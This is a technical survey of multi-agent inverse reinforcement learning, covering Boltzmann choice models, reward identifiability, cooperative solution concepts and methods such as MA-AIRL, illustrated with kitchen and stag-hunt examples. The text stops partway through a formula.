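# Inverse reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperation, compared with proxy and intervention methods

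## Preferences, rewards and cooperation: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to states and actions, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Multi-agent IRL does the same for several people or machines whose actions affect one another.

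Teams often have to act on preferences that nobody has written down. Suresh (2024), in *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a robot arm and a person at the same conveyor belt to sort onions. Each had to pick up an onion, inspect it for blemishes, and either drop it in a bin or return it to the belt, while keeping out of the other's way. In one run, the robot predicted that the person would discard an onion and acted accordingly. The person judged the onion good and put it back, so both placed onions on the belt at the same moment, a clash the robot was supposed to avoid.

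A designer could try to write the reward by hand, which is easy for some tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where no such number is obvious. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) points out that hand-tuning becomes more difficult with each added agent, because the agents may have quite different goals. Inferring rewards from behaviour can work at scale when people act alone and don't have to coordinate with a partner. The largest real application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

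Researchers who want a team of agents to serve unwritten preferences have three broad options. They can infer the reward from behaviour (IRL) and have the agents act on it. They can optimise a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as a game score or a user rating, and hope that it tracks what the person wants. Or they can intervene, either by guiding one agent to steer the whole team (a targeted intervention) or by letting a person override an agent's action and using the override as a training signal (human takeover).

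These options overlap. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration, a physical push, a press of the off switch and even a hand-written proxy reward as evidence about one underlying reward. A takeover can therefore steer the team immediately and later be used to infer that reward. The distinction still matters because a team can score well on its task while serving its members badly. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which proposes a method for steering human-machine teams, warns that a poorly aligned AI teammate could "over-optimize for task reward at the expense of user preferences".

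The literature also uses "proxy" for a simulated person. A human proxy model plays the human's part while a robot trains, or while researchers test it. One experiment can contain both kinds of proxy. For example, a robot might practise with a simulated cook and collect points for each soup as a proxy reward. The robot learns to pursue the wrong goal if the points are wrong. Even with the right goal, it may still fail with a real partner if the simulated cook is inaccurate.

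### Markov games and rewards

The standard model of a team at work is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. In the notation of Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, it is a tuple

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀).

N is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and Rᵢ is agent i's reward function. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and b₀ specifies where play begins. All agents see the state and act at the same time. A policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of agent i's actions in each state, and the agent's value is its expected total discounted reward. That value depends on every agent's policy, so a cook's expected reward can change when the other cook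 changes habits, even if the first cook keeps the same policy.

Multi-agent IRL tries to recover the missing reward functions of a Markov game from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions every agent took in them. Imitation learning uses the same recordings to copy the policies directly. Finding a reward takes more work, but Yu and colleagues argue that a reward function describes the task more compactly and carries over better to new settings. For example, a policy copied from one kitchen may be of little use in another with the stove on the opposite wall, but an agent can use the reward function to learn a new policy there.

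Team members may share one reward function or each have their own. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) test their method on both cases in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks each get 10 points whenever either delivers an onion soup, so their interests coincide. In a four-way traffic junction, each driver gets 2 points for reaching their own destination and −4 for a collision, so they all want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Assistance games are a special case of shared reward, with one person and one machine, in which only the person knows the reward function.

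A shared reward does not guarantee coordination. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents each pick one of three actions and both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Play B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A central controller would have both agents play A for a reward of 10. An agent whose partner is still choosing at random averages −3.33 from A, −4.67 from B and 1.33 from C, so it plays C. If both learn this way, they settle on C and receive 4. They lack a convention, a way of coordinating that works because both partners follow it. An observer may therefore see two agents always receive 4 even though both would much rather have 10.

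### Choice with mistakes

To get from behaviour to reward, an observer needs an assumption about how people choose. Perfect rationality is too brittle, because one careless slip would rule out the true reward for good. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Written in full, the probability of a choice c is

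P(c) = exp(β · U(c)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′)),

where U(c) is the expected reward of c and the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best option every time. Economists reached the same formula by another road. Rawat and Rust explain that it also describes somebody who always chooses optimally, but on the basis of passing influences that the researcher cannot see. What looks like noise need not be error.

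For example, a cook prefers either tomato soup or onion soup, and an observer gives each possibility a probability of one half. The preferred soup is worth 2 to the cook and the other is worth 1. If β is 1, a cook who prefers tomato reaches for tomatoes with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and a cook who prefers onion does so with probability of about 0.27.

Suppose the cook reaches for tomatoes. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds that the cook prefers tomatoes by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Even odds become 2.7 to 1 after one such choice, 7.4 to 1 after two and 20 to 1 after three. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

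People seem to infer preferences in much this way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) showed participants 47 choices made by others and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. The rankings were in line with the predictions of a model that inverts a theory of choice.

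The observer's confidence depends on the assumed value of β. With β = 3, the observer would have reached the same belief of 0.95 after one tomato instead of three. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference. The issue also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's comparisons between outputs and relies on the same choice model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches hold β fixed.

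Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the formula, which is that people often depart from the best choice in systematic ways, whereas Boltzmann noise has no such pattern. For example, people react to how an option is framed, and they fear losses more than they value gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a reward function is only a representation of preferences, and one that presumes a person can rank any two outcomes. A cook may have no settled preference between soup and salad. The simplification seems tolerable to me for a narrow task like choosing between two soups, but much less so for representing what somebody wants from a working life.

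### Adding the teammate

Now a second cook stands in front of the onions, and the first cook again takes tomatoes three times. With the onions out of reach, the first cook would take tomatoes with probability 1 whichever ingredient they preferred. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the observer's belief that the cook prefers tomatoes should stay at 0.5. An observer who leaves the second cook out of the model will still arrive at 0.95.

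The error lies in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over options the cook did not have. Jeon and colleagues identify this as a general risk of learning from demonstrations. The observer does not see the set of options and has to assume one, which may be wrong. People appear to take the set of options into account when they learn from choices. In Schachner's *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, participants who wanted to learn about a stranger preferred to see the stranger's choice from a larger set of objects rather than from a smaller one.

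One could repair the calculation without modelling a second agent by treating the teammate as a fixed part of the environment, so that the kitchen has no reachable onions. This is correct as long as the teammate's policy never changes, since the first cook then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but Garrido-Merchán stresses that the equivalence no longer holds once all the agents are learning. A teammate who steps aside after seeing the first cook hesitate, for example, can't be treated as a fixed part of the kitchen. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *MA-UITD* that earlier models of social inference typically treated other individuals as part of the environment, whereas a Markov game gives them their own actions, policies and rewards.

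Teammates can also distort the evidence without blocking anything. Suppose a soup needs two portions of the same ingredient, one from each cook, and a mismatched pair is worth nothing. The first cook expects the other to bring tomatoes nine times in ten. For a cook who prefers tomato, tomatoes are now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and onions 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For one who prefers onion the figures are 0.9 and 0.2. Both will mostly take tomatoes, and three tomatoes in a row tell the observer rather little:

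| Situation | Chance of tomato if the cook prefers tomato | Chance of tomato if the cook prefers onion | Belief in "prefers tomato" after three tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook chooses freely | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Teammate blocks the onions | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ingredients must match, and the cook expects tomatoes | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The general formula behind the last row averages over what the agent expects its teammates to do:

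πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(β · E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]).

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, Qᵢ is the long-run reward agent i can expect after its own action and theirs, and E is the average over agent i's expectations of what its teammates will do. Both Haynam and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues build their methods on a version of this formula. An agent's choice now depends on both its preferences and its expectations, so an observer who wants to infer the preferences must also determine the expectations. Zhang and colleagues estimate them from the recordings, assuming that each agent predicts its teammates' actions roughly correctly.

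Game theory has a stricter condition, that everyone's expectations match everyone's behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the matching kitchen, "both bring tomatoes" is a Nash equilibrium even if both cooks prefer onion soup, because a cook who switches alone gets no soup. Yu and colleagues see the assumption that agents never take a worse action as a drawback of Nash equilibrium for IRL, because real demonstrators sometimes do.

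Quantal response equilibrium drops that assumption. Every agent is Boltzmann-rational and responds to the others' actual, error-prone policies. Suppose both cooks prefer tomato, β = 1, and each starts by expecting the other to take tomatoes with probability 0.9. Each then takes tomatoes with probability 0.85, so the expectation was too high. Expecting 0.85 lowers the probability to 0.82, and repeating this step brings it to about 0.80, where expectation and behaviour agree. If both cooks prefer onion, the same procedure lowers the probability of taking tomatoes to about 0.20, so the tomato habit does not last.

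Cooperation on an option nobody prefers can persist among more reliable choosers. At β = 5, two cooks who would both rather have onion soup can keep bringing tomatoes 99% of the time, each because the other does. Recordings of that kitchen would show nearly flawless cooperation on the soup neither cook wants. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that a single observed equilibrium can fit very different reward functions, and this example suggests why.

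## Checking what the available behaviour can reveal

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, up to some known ambiguity. Researchers should check identifiability before they choose an algorithm. If many rewards fit the recordings equally well, more recordings of the same kind won't help to distinguish them.

### Ambiguity with one agent

Some ambiguity arises even when a person works alone. A reward of zero in every state makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such rescaling is harmless, because it preserves the order of the person's preferences.

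Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. The agent collects a state's potential on arrival and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

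For example, suppose a cook gets a reward of 10 for putting an onion in the pot and nothing for picking one up, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the state "holding an onion" has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 4.5 for the pick-up and 5 for the pot. The total discounted reward from the start is 9 in both versions. A cook who picks up the onion and puts it back gets a total of 0 in both versions, because the shaped reward of 4.5 is cancelled by a penalty of 5 one step later, which discounts to 4.5. A recording of this kitchen therefore could not show whether the cook likes holding onions.

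That causes no problem until the kitchen changes. Suppose the observer has stored the shaped reward as a score for each state and action, ignoring the next state, and gives it to a robot in a kitchen where the onions are stuck to the shelf. The robot earns 4.5 for every failed grab. Recordings from kitchens that work in different ways would reduce this kind of ambiguity.

### What a team adds

Freihaut and Ramponi use a stag hunt to show how much worse the problem becomes with two agents. Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. In the paper's numerical example, each hunter gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and 0 if they choose differently. (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both Nash equilibria.

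Suppose an observer only ever sees both hunters choose Stag. If this is an equilibrium, the first hunter does at least as well with Stag as with Hare when the second hunts stag, and the same holds for the second hunter. Those two comparisons are all the observer has, and every other payoff can take any value. Freihaut and Ramponi give two reward tables that fit (the first hunter's payoff comes first):

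| Choices | True game | Fitting reward 1 | Fitting reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First Stag, second Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First Hare, second Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under fitting reward 1, Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. A robot that had learned this reward would keep hunting stag beside a partner who always takes hare, and would get 0 instead of 1. Fitting reward 2 changes the game, with new equilibria in which the hunters make different choices.

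Knowing that the team shares one reward function solves only part of the problem. An observer who watches the two learners stuck on a payoff of 4 in Garrido-Merchán's game learns only that neither could do better by switching alone. The recordings contain no evidence about what would happen if both switched, which someone trying to help the team would need to know.

Freihaut and Ramponi also describe the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards that fit an observed equilibrium. If every agent always takes one particular action in each state, a reward fits when it has the form

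Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Aᵢ(s, a).

Here a is a joint action (one action for each agent), Vᵢ is any function of the state, and the sum runs over possible next states. The first two terms are again potential-based shaping, with −Vᵢ as the potential. Aᵢ is zero when everyone takes the observed action, zero or more when only agent i departs from it, and any number when a teammate departs from it. Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula does not allow arbitrary values in this last case, but without them it would exclude their own stag-hunt examples.

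The unconstrained part grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions in every state. For either agent, the observer can compare the observed joint action with 4 others and knows nothing about the remaining 20. Four agents have 625 joint actions, and for each agent the observer knows nothing about 620 of them.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a possible fix, which is to accept only rewards that explain every equilibrium of the true game. But they note that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, and a team with a settled convention will display only one. Researchers can also add comparisons by observing the same agent in several groups. Zhang and colleagues more modestly look for a reward compatible with the recordings, without claiming it is the true one. They let each agent's reward depend only on the state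 the team arrives in. This leaves one unknown per state for each agent, however many joint actions there are, but a reward of this form cannot represent a preference about how the team gets there.

### Why imperfect choices help

If an agent never takes an action, the observer can't tell whether the action is slightly worse or disastrous. Boltzmann-rational agents take every action some of the time, but worse actions less often. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use entropy-regularised games, in which each agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, and a larger bonus corresponds to a smaller β.

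In their stag hunt, one hunter has a β of 0.5 and chooses Stag 78% of the time, and the other has a β of 1 and chooses Stag 89% of the time. (The paper presents 0.5 and 1 as weights on randomness, but its figures only work if they act as β.) Let A be the payoff when both hunt stag, B the payoff for taking hare while the partner hunts stag, C the payoff for hunting stag alone, and D the payoff when both take hare. Inverting the Boltzmann formula gives each hunter's expected advantage from Stag, which is the logarithm of the odds divided by β:

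0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = ln(0.89/0.11)/1 ≈ 2.09

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, which matches the true game and rules out both misleading tables.

The four payoffs remain unknown. If we add 100 to both A and B, neither hunter behaves differently, because each compares only their own options. But each now cares far more about whether the other hunts stag. This matters for a robot that is supposed to help a person, because in a one-round game the person's choices are evidence of what they want to do given the robot's action, but not of which action they want the robot to take.

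More generally, Freihaut and Ramponi show that with single-agent theory, an observer can learn the reward for each of an agent's actions only as an average over what its teammates usually do, not for each combination of actions. They recover the full reward, up to a constant, in zero-sum games where the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each player's action. The rewards in most teamwork, including the soup with matching ingredients, don't split this way.

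Freihaut and Ramponi also say that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, so the observer would not have to work out which equilibrium the team has settled on. I think this is too strong for cooperative teams. The result they appear to rely on, from *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), covers networks of games whose suitably weighted payoffs sum to zero. For two-player coordination games with two actions each, *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) defines a critical level of noise above which only one quantal response equilibrium remains. In the stag hunt above, two hunters with a β of 1 have a single equilibrium, in which they choose Stag 94% of the time. With a β of 4, they can settle on choosing Stag almost always or only 3% of the time.

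A team's history can determine which behaviour the observer sees. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) simulates a stag hunt in which Hare is the safer choice and both players learn as they play. If either player experiments enough for a while, both end up on Hare after the experimenting stops, even if they started on Stag, where together they would each get twice the reward. Two teams with the same rewards and rationality can therefore produce opposite recordings.

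### How much data

Freihaut and Ramponi also give the first bounds on how many samples multi-agent IRL needs. For a Nash equilibrium without noise, the number is of order

γ² R²max · |S| · |A₁| × … × |Aₙ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Rmax is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Aᵢ| is the number of actions open to agent i. The tolerance ε limits how much any agent could gain, in the true game, by departing from the policies that the inferred reward produces (the Nash imitation gap).

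The bound grows with the product of the agents' action counts, so it rises quickly with team size. Going from two agents to four, with five actions each, increases the number of joint actions from 25 to 625 and so multiplies the bound by 25. Halving ε multiplies it by 4. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which means planning further ahead, multiplies it by about 12,000.

For two players in a quantal response equilibrium, the bound also divides by the fourth power of the smallest action probability, so it grows 10,000-fold if the rarest action falls from 10% of choices to 1%. Noise therefore helps the observer only if the agents make each kind of mistake often enough for its frequency to be estimated.

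These are upper bounds for a simple scheme that samples every state and joint action equally often, so a better method might need less data. But the scheme also assumes that the researcher can try any joint action in any state. This is impossible with recordings of a real team, which may contain thousands of hours of only one convention.

### What the observer assumes about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption, made so far, that the observer knows how the agents choose. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and any reward function fits it, because there is always some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function.

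A cook who always reaches for tomatoes may like them and choose well, dislike them and reliably choose the worst option, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three combinations of preference and way of choosing predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so observing the cook in more kitchens doesn't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without further assumptions, an observer can't rule out losing at least half as much reward as in the worst possible case.

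Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't identify a person's preferences. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A planner that merely repeats the observed policy is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple. Part of this argument is informal, since program length depends on the programming language.

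One mild assumption rules out the implausible case in which cooks try to get the soup they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption cannot come from the behaviour itself. In practice, I would worry more about ordinary human weaknesses than about this case.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when her route takes her close to a doughnut shop. In a related test, a simulated agent eats doughnuts on two trips out of three. Under a model that allows only for random noise, these choices imply that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model also allows for temptation, by dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

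That conclusion is tentative, but it reverses the one reached by assuming only noise. In an experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice also favoured temptation as the explanation when it later chose a doughnut. The method depends on the researcher having thought of the right weakness beforehand. If the agent may also hold false beliefs, for instance about whether a noodle shop is open, more explanations fit the same route.

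Wrong assumptions about the person's options can also mislead the observer, as with the cook whose teammate blocked the onions. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

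Freedman and colleagues simulate several versions of this mistake on grids with patches of lava, and measure how much reward the robot loses compared with one given the person's real options. When the robot's assumed set included all the real options plus a better one that the person lacked, the average loss was 0.23. When the set also left out some of the real options, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person has only bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot compares that route only with better ones and infers that the person likes lava.

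They suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This seems sensible for options the robot can't check, although the evidence is 24 simulated cases for each type of mistake, and the median loss was zero in all of them. In a team, the options change whenever a teammate moves, and a robot that can see this should leave out the blocked options.

### When the person is still learning

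*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching a learner who may not yet know its own preferences. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards it receives. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. A Boltzmann learner chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated rewards, and its estimates approach the true rewards.

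| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| An action about as good as the best one | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

"Guaranteed" here means that the observer's average error goes to zero as the recording gets longer. For the no-regret learner, the observer guesses that the learner's latest action is the best one. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's.

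The impossibility proof uses a learner who takes the same action every time. This learner has no regret if that action is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, or if all actions are worth the same. The recording is identical in both cases, so any guess by the observer will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the recording is.

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying the inferior actions, so the observer can estimate each action's reward by counting how often the learner has taken it, taking the logarithm and dividing by β. If the learner's total error over t rounds grows like √t, the observer's total error over T rounds grows roughly like √(T log T), so the average error shrinks. The guarantee requires a known β and starts only once the learner has tried every action. It also implies a version of the first row's result, since an observer who knows every reward accurately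 can pick a good action, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a sharper bound.

These theorems all concern one learner in a fixed environment, so they don't help to explain why a cook in a kitchen with a new teammate switches from tomatoes to onions. The cook may have discovered a preference for onion soup, or may have learned that the teammate always brings onions.

### Recovering reward and rationality together

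Recent work on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, looks more encouraging. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both players are in a quantal response equilibrium with known rationality, and that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies give m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights. The solution is unique exactly when d of those equations are independent. Otherwise, the method returns all the weights that fit.

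In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) drop the assumption that the observer knows how rational the players are. This creates a new ambiguity, because careful players with little at stake behave exactly like careless players with a lot at stake. Virk and colleagues resolve it by fixing the overall size of the reward weights in advance. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, their estimate of the weights had an error of 0.12, while a standard method had an error of 0.50 when it assumed half the true noise level and 1.04 when it assumed double. Their method still recovers the relative importance of the features if the researcher fixes the wrong overall size.

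This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Virk and colleagues assume a Boltzmann planner and estimate one parameter of it. A player who gives in to temptation would still mislead them.

The results carry over only partly to cooperation, and neither paper proves a cooperative version. The algebra also works for two teammates with a shared reward if one changes a sign in the second player's equations, and the same independence condition determines whether the solution is unique. But two cooks with five actions each provide only eight equations per state, so the researcher has to describe their shared payoff with at most eight features. If the cooks have separate rewards, each cook's choices provide only four equations for that cook's own reward.

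A cooperative game can have more than one equilibrium, so recordings from different pairs cannot be freely pooled. Suppose half of the stag-hunting pairs with a β of 4 have settled on Stag and half on Hare. In the pooled data, hunters choose Stag about 51% of the time, which under the standard calculation implies that they hardly care which they choose, although every pair has a strong reason to stick with its convention. Even with the correct reward, a robot would still have to find out which convention its partner follows. The theory remains thin outside zero-sum games, and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the understanding of identifiability in multi-agent IRL as limited.

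### A checklist before fitting a model

1. Decide what the reward is for. Predicting the same team in the same kitchen requires much less than helping a new team in a new one.
2. List the joint actions that never occur in the recordings, especially those in which several people change their behaviour at once.
3. Look for two very different rewards that both fit, and work out what the robot would do under each. If it would do the same thing, the ambiguity doesn't matter for this purpose.
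4. Sort the recordings by convention before pooling them.
5. Repeat the inference with a different β, a larger set of options and at least one plausible human bias. Treat any preference that flips as unknown.
6. Compare early recordings with late ones. If the behaviour drifts, find out whether the person was still learning, and about what.
7. Where the answer is still open, change the layout or the teammates, or ask the person, instead of recording more of the same.

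## Inferring rewards from recordings of a team

If the recordings look informative enough to fit, the researcher has to decide how the team coordinated before choosing an algorithm, because the same behaviour can imply different rewards under different kinds of coordination.

### How the team coordinated

Suppose recordings show two people sharing a kitchen, one of whom washes the dishes every evening while the other cooks. An observer who assumes that each person pursues their own interests will infer that the washer likes washing at least as much as cooking. If the observer instead assumes that they act for the good of the pair, the washer may hate washing, as long as the other person gains more from the arrangement than the washer loses.

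*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) assumes that a central controller directs the whole team. In its example, the controller directs four traffic signals, two of them near a highway. Each signal has its own reward, and the controller maximises a weighted sum of the four rewards, with more weight on the signals near the highway. The observer sees the signals' actions but not the controller, and infers each signal's reward from those actions. The method uses the average reward per step instead of a discounted total, because discounting can lead to short-sighted policies.

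In a test on a 5×5 grid, a hand-coded controller steered agents to the centre, and the inferred values peaked there and decreased in every direction. In the traffic test, the controller always took one particular action in the five states the paper lists, but the learned policy took it only 30 to 43% of the time. Natarajan and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage that sometimes lets the learner outperform the expert. It may also mean that the inferred reward hardly distinguished the controller's choice from the alternatives.

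*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) sets out five possible assumptions for two players, which game theorists call solution concepts.

| Solution concept | What the observer assumes about the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | No other joint action would give the pair a higher total |
| Coordination equilibrium | Neither player gains by switching alone, and no other joint action would give either player more |
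| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Neither player gains by switching alone, and no other Nash equilibrium has a higher total |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Neither player gains by ignoring a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no other arrangement of this kind has a higher total |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Neither player gains by switching alone, and neither is hurt if the other switches |

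Cooperative strategies and coordination equilibria matter most for teamwork. In a coordination equilibrium, selfish players cooperate because their interests coincide. For example, two hunters who both choose Stag get 3 each, the most the game offers. A cooperative strategy gives the players the highest total reward, which may require one of them to make a sacrifice. Suppose the dishwashing arrangement is worth −1 to the washer and 6 to the other cook, while two cooks at the stove get 2 each. Washing is a cooperative strategy because it gives the higher total, 5 against 4, but it is not a coordination equilibrium because the washer would be better off cooking.

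An observer who assumes that the team follows a cooperative strategy can make many more comparisons. If two cooks have five actions each, the observer can compare the recorded joint action with all 24 others, instead of only 4 per cook. But the conditions that Lin and colleagues derive involve only the sum of the two rewards, so they all still hold if we move 10 points from one cook's reward to the other's. The observer therefore can't tell from the recordings whether the washer dislikes washing, and has to rely on prior assumptions to divide the total between the cooks.

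A more serious drawback is that the observer assumes the team has already succeeded. An observer who treated the behaviour of the two stuck learners in Garrido-Merchán's game as a cooperative strategy would infer that no joint action gives them more than 4 each on average, when one gives them 10. The observer would then rule out the improvement that an assistant should suggest.

Lin and colleagues say that the observer must know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. The more recent *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) offers a partial check. Before reconstructing any rewards, it tests whether behaviour is consistent with Pareto efficiency, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse. The test is a linear program, and a version for noisy data has a provable limit on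 its Type-I error (the rate at which it wrongly rejects its null hypothesis). The test applies to agents with different objectives under shared linear constraints, and the paper's worked example is a group of drones.

### What is lost by ignoring the other agent

A researcher could avoid these choices by treating everyone but one agent as part of the environment and using a single-agent method. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, measured how much worse this works than a multi-agent method. In their game, two players compete for a ball on a 4×5 grid. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a fixed probability (0.6 in the recorded games). The observer knows both players' policies exactly and has to infer which squares are goals and how likely a shot is to succeed from each position.

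One player then planned with the rewards inferred by the single-agent method, and the other with those inferred by the multi-agent method. They played 5,000 rounds under each of several conditions. With two of the three sets of prior assumptions, the player with the multi-agent rewards won every game that had a winner. With the third, this player won 62 to 77%, depending on how easily the ball changed hands. Two players with the true rewards would have been evenly matched.

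Lin and colleagues suspect that the single-agent method fails to capture information about the equilibrium. Their equations show one way this can happen. The method gives each action a single score, averaged over what the other player did in the recordings, and that score is out of date once the other player changes tactics.

The soccer players are opponents, so this experiment says little about teammates. The 2018 paper by Lin and colleagues comes closer, with two players who walk across a grid to their goals and get a reward on arrival. In the coordination version, neither gets anything unless both arrive at the same time. The table gives the average error in the inferred rewards for the first of two grids, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1:

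| How the players behaved | Method with the correct solution concept | Single-agent method | Method that assumes a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |

The single-agent method did worst in the coordination version, where the reward depends on both players' last steps and the method can use only one player's. But modelling the teammate doesn't guarantee an improvement. For the cooperative strategy, the single-agent method had a smaller error than the method that modelled both players but wrongly assumed a Nash equilibrium. The results for the correct solution concept are a best case, because the players behaved exactly as the method assumed.

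### MA-AIRL: learning a reward by telling copies from originals

These early methods work only in small games with known policies. Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL (multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) in 2019 for larger games, in which the researcher has recordings and a simulator but no description of how the environment works.

MA-AIRL rests on a particular model of teamwork. Imagine that the agents take turns to reconsider their actions. Each looks at what the others are doing, chooses a response with the Boltzmann formula, and leaves the next agent to do the same. After many turns, the frequency of each joint action settles down. Yu and colleagues call the result a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-round game where all agents share a reward r, it has a simple form:

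P(a) ∝ exp(β · r(a)),

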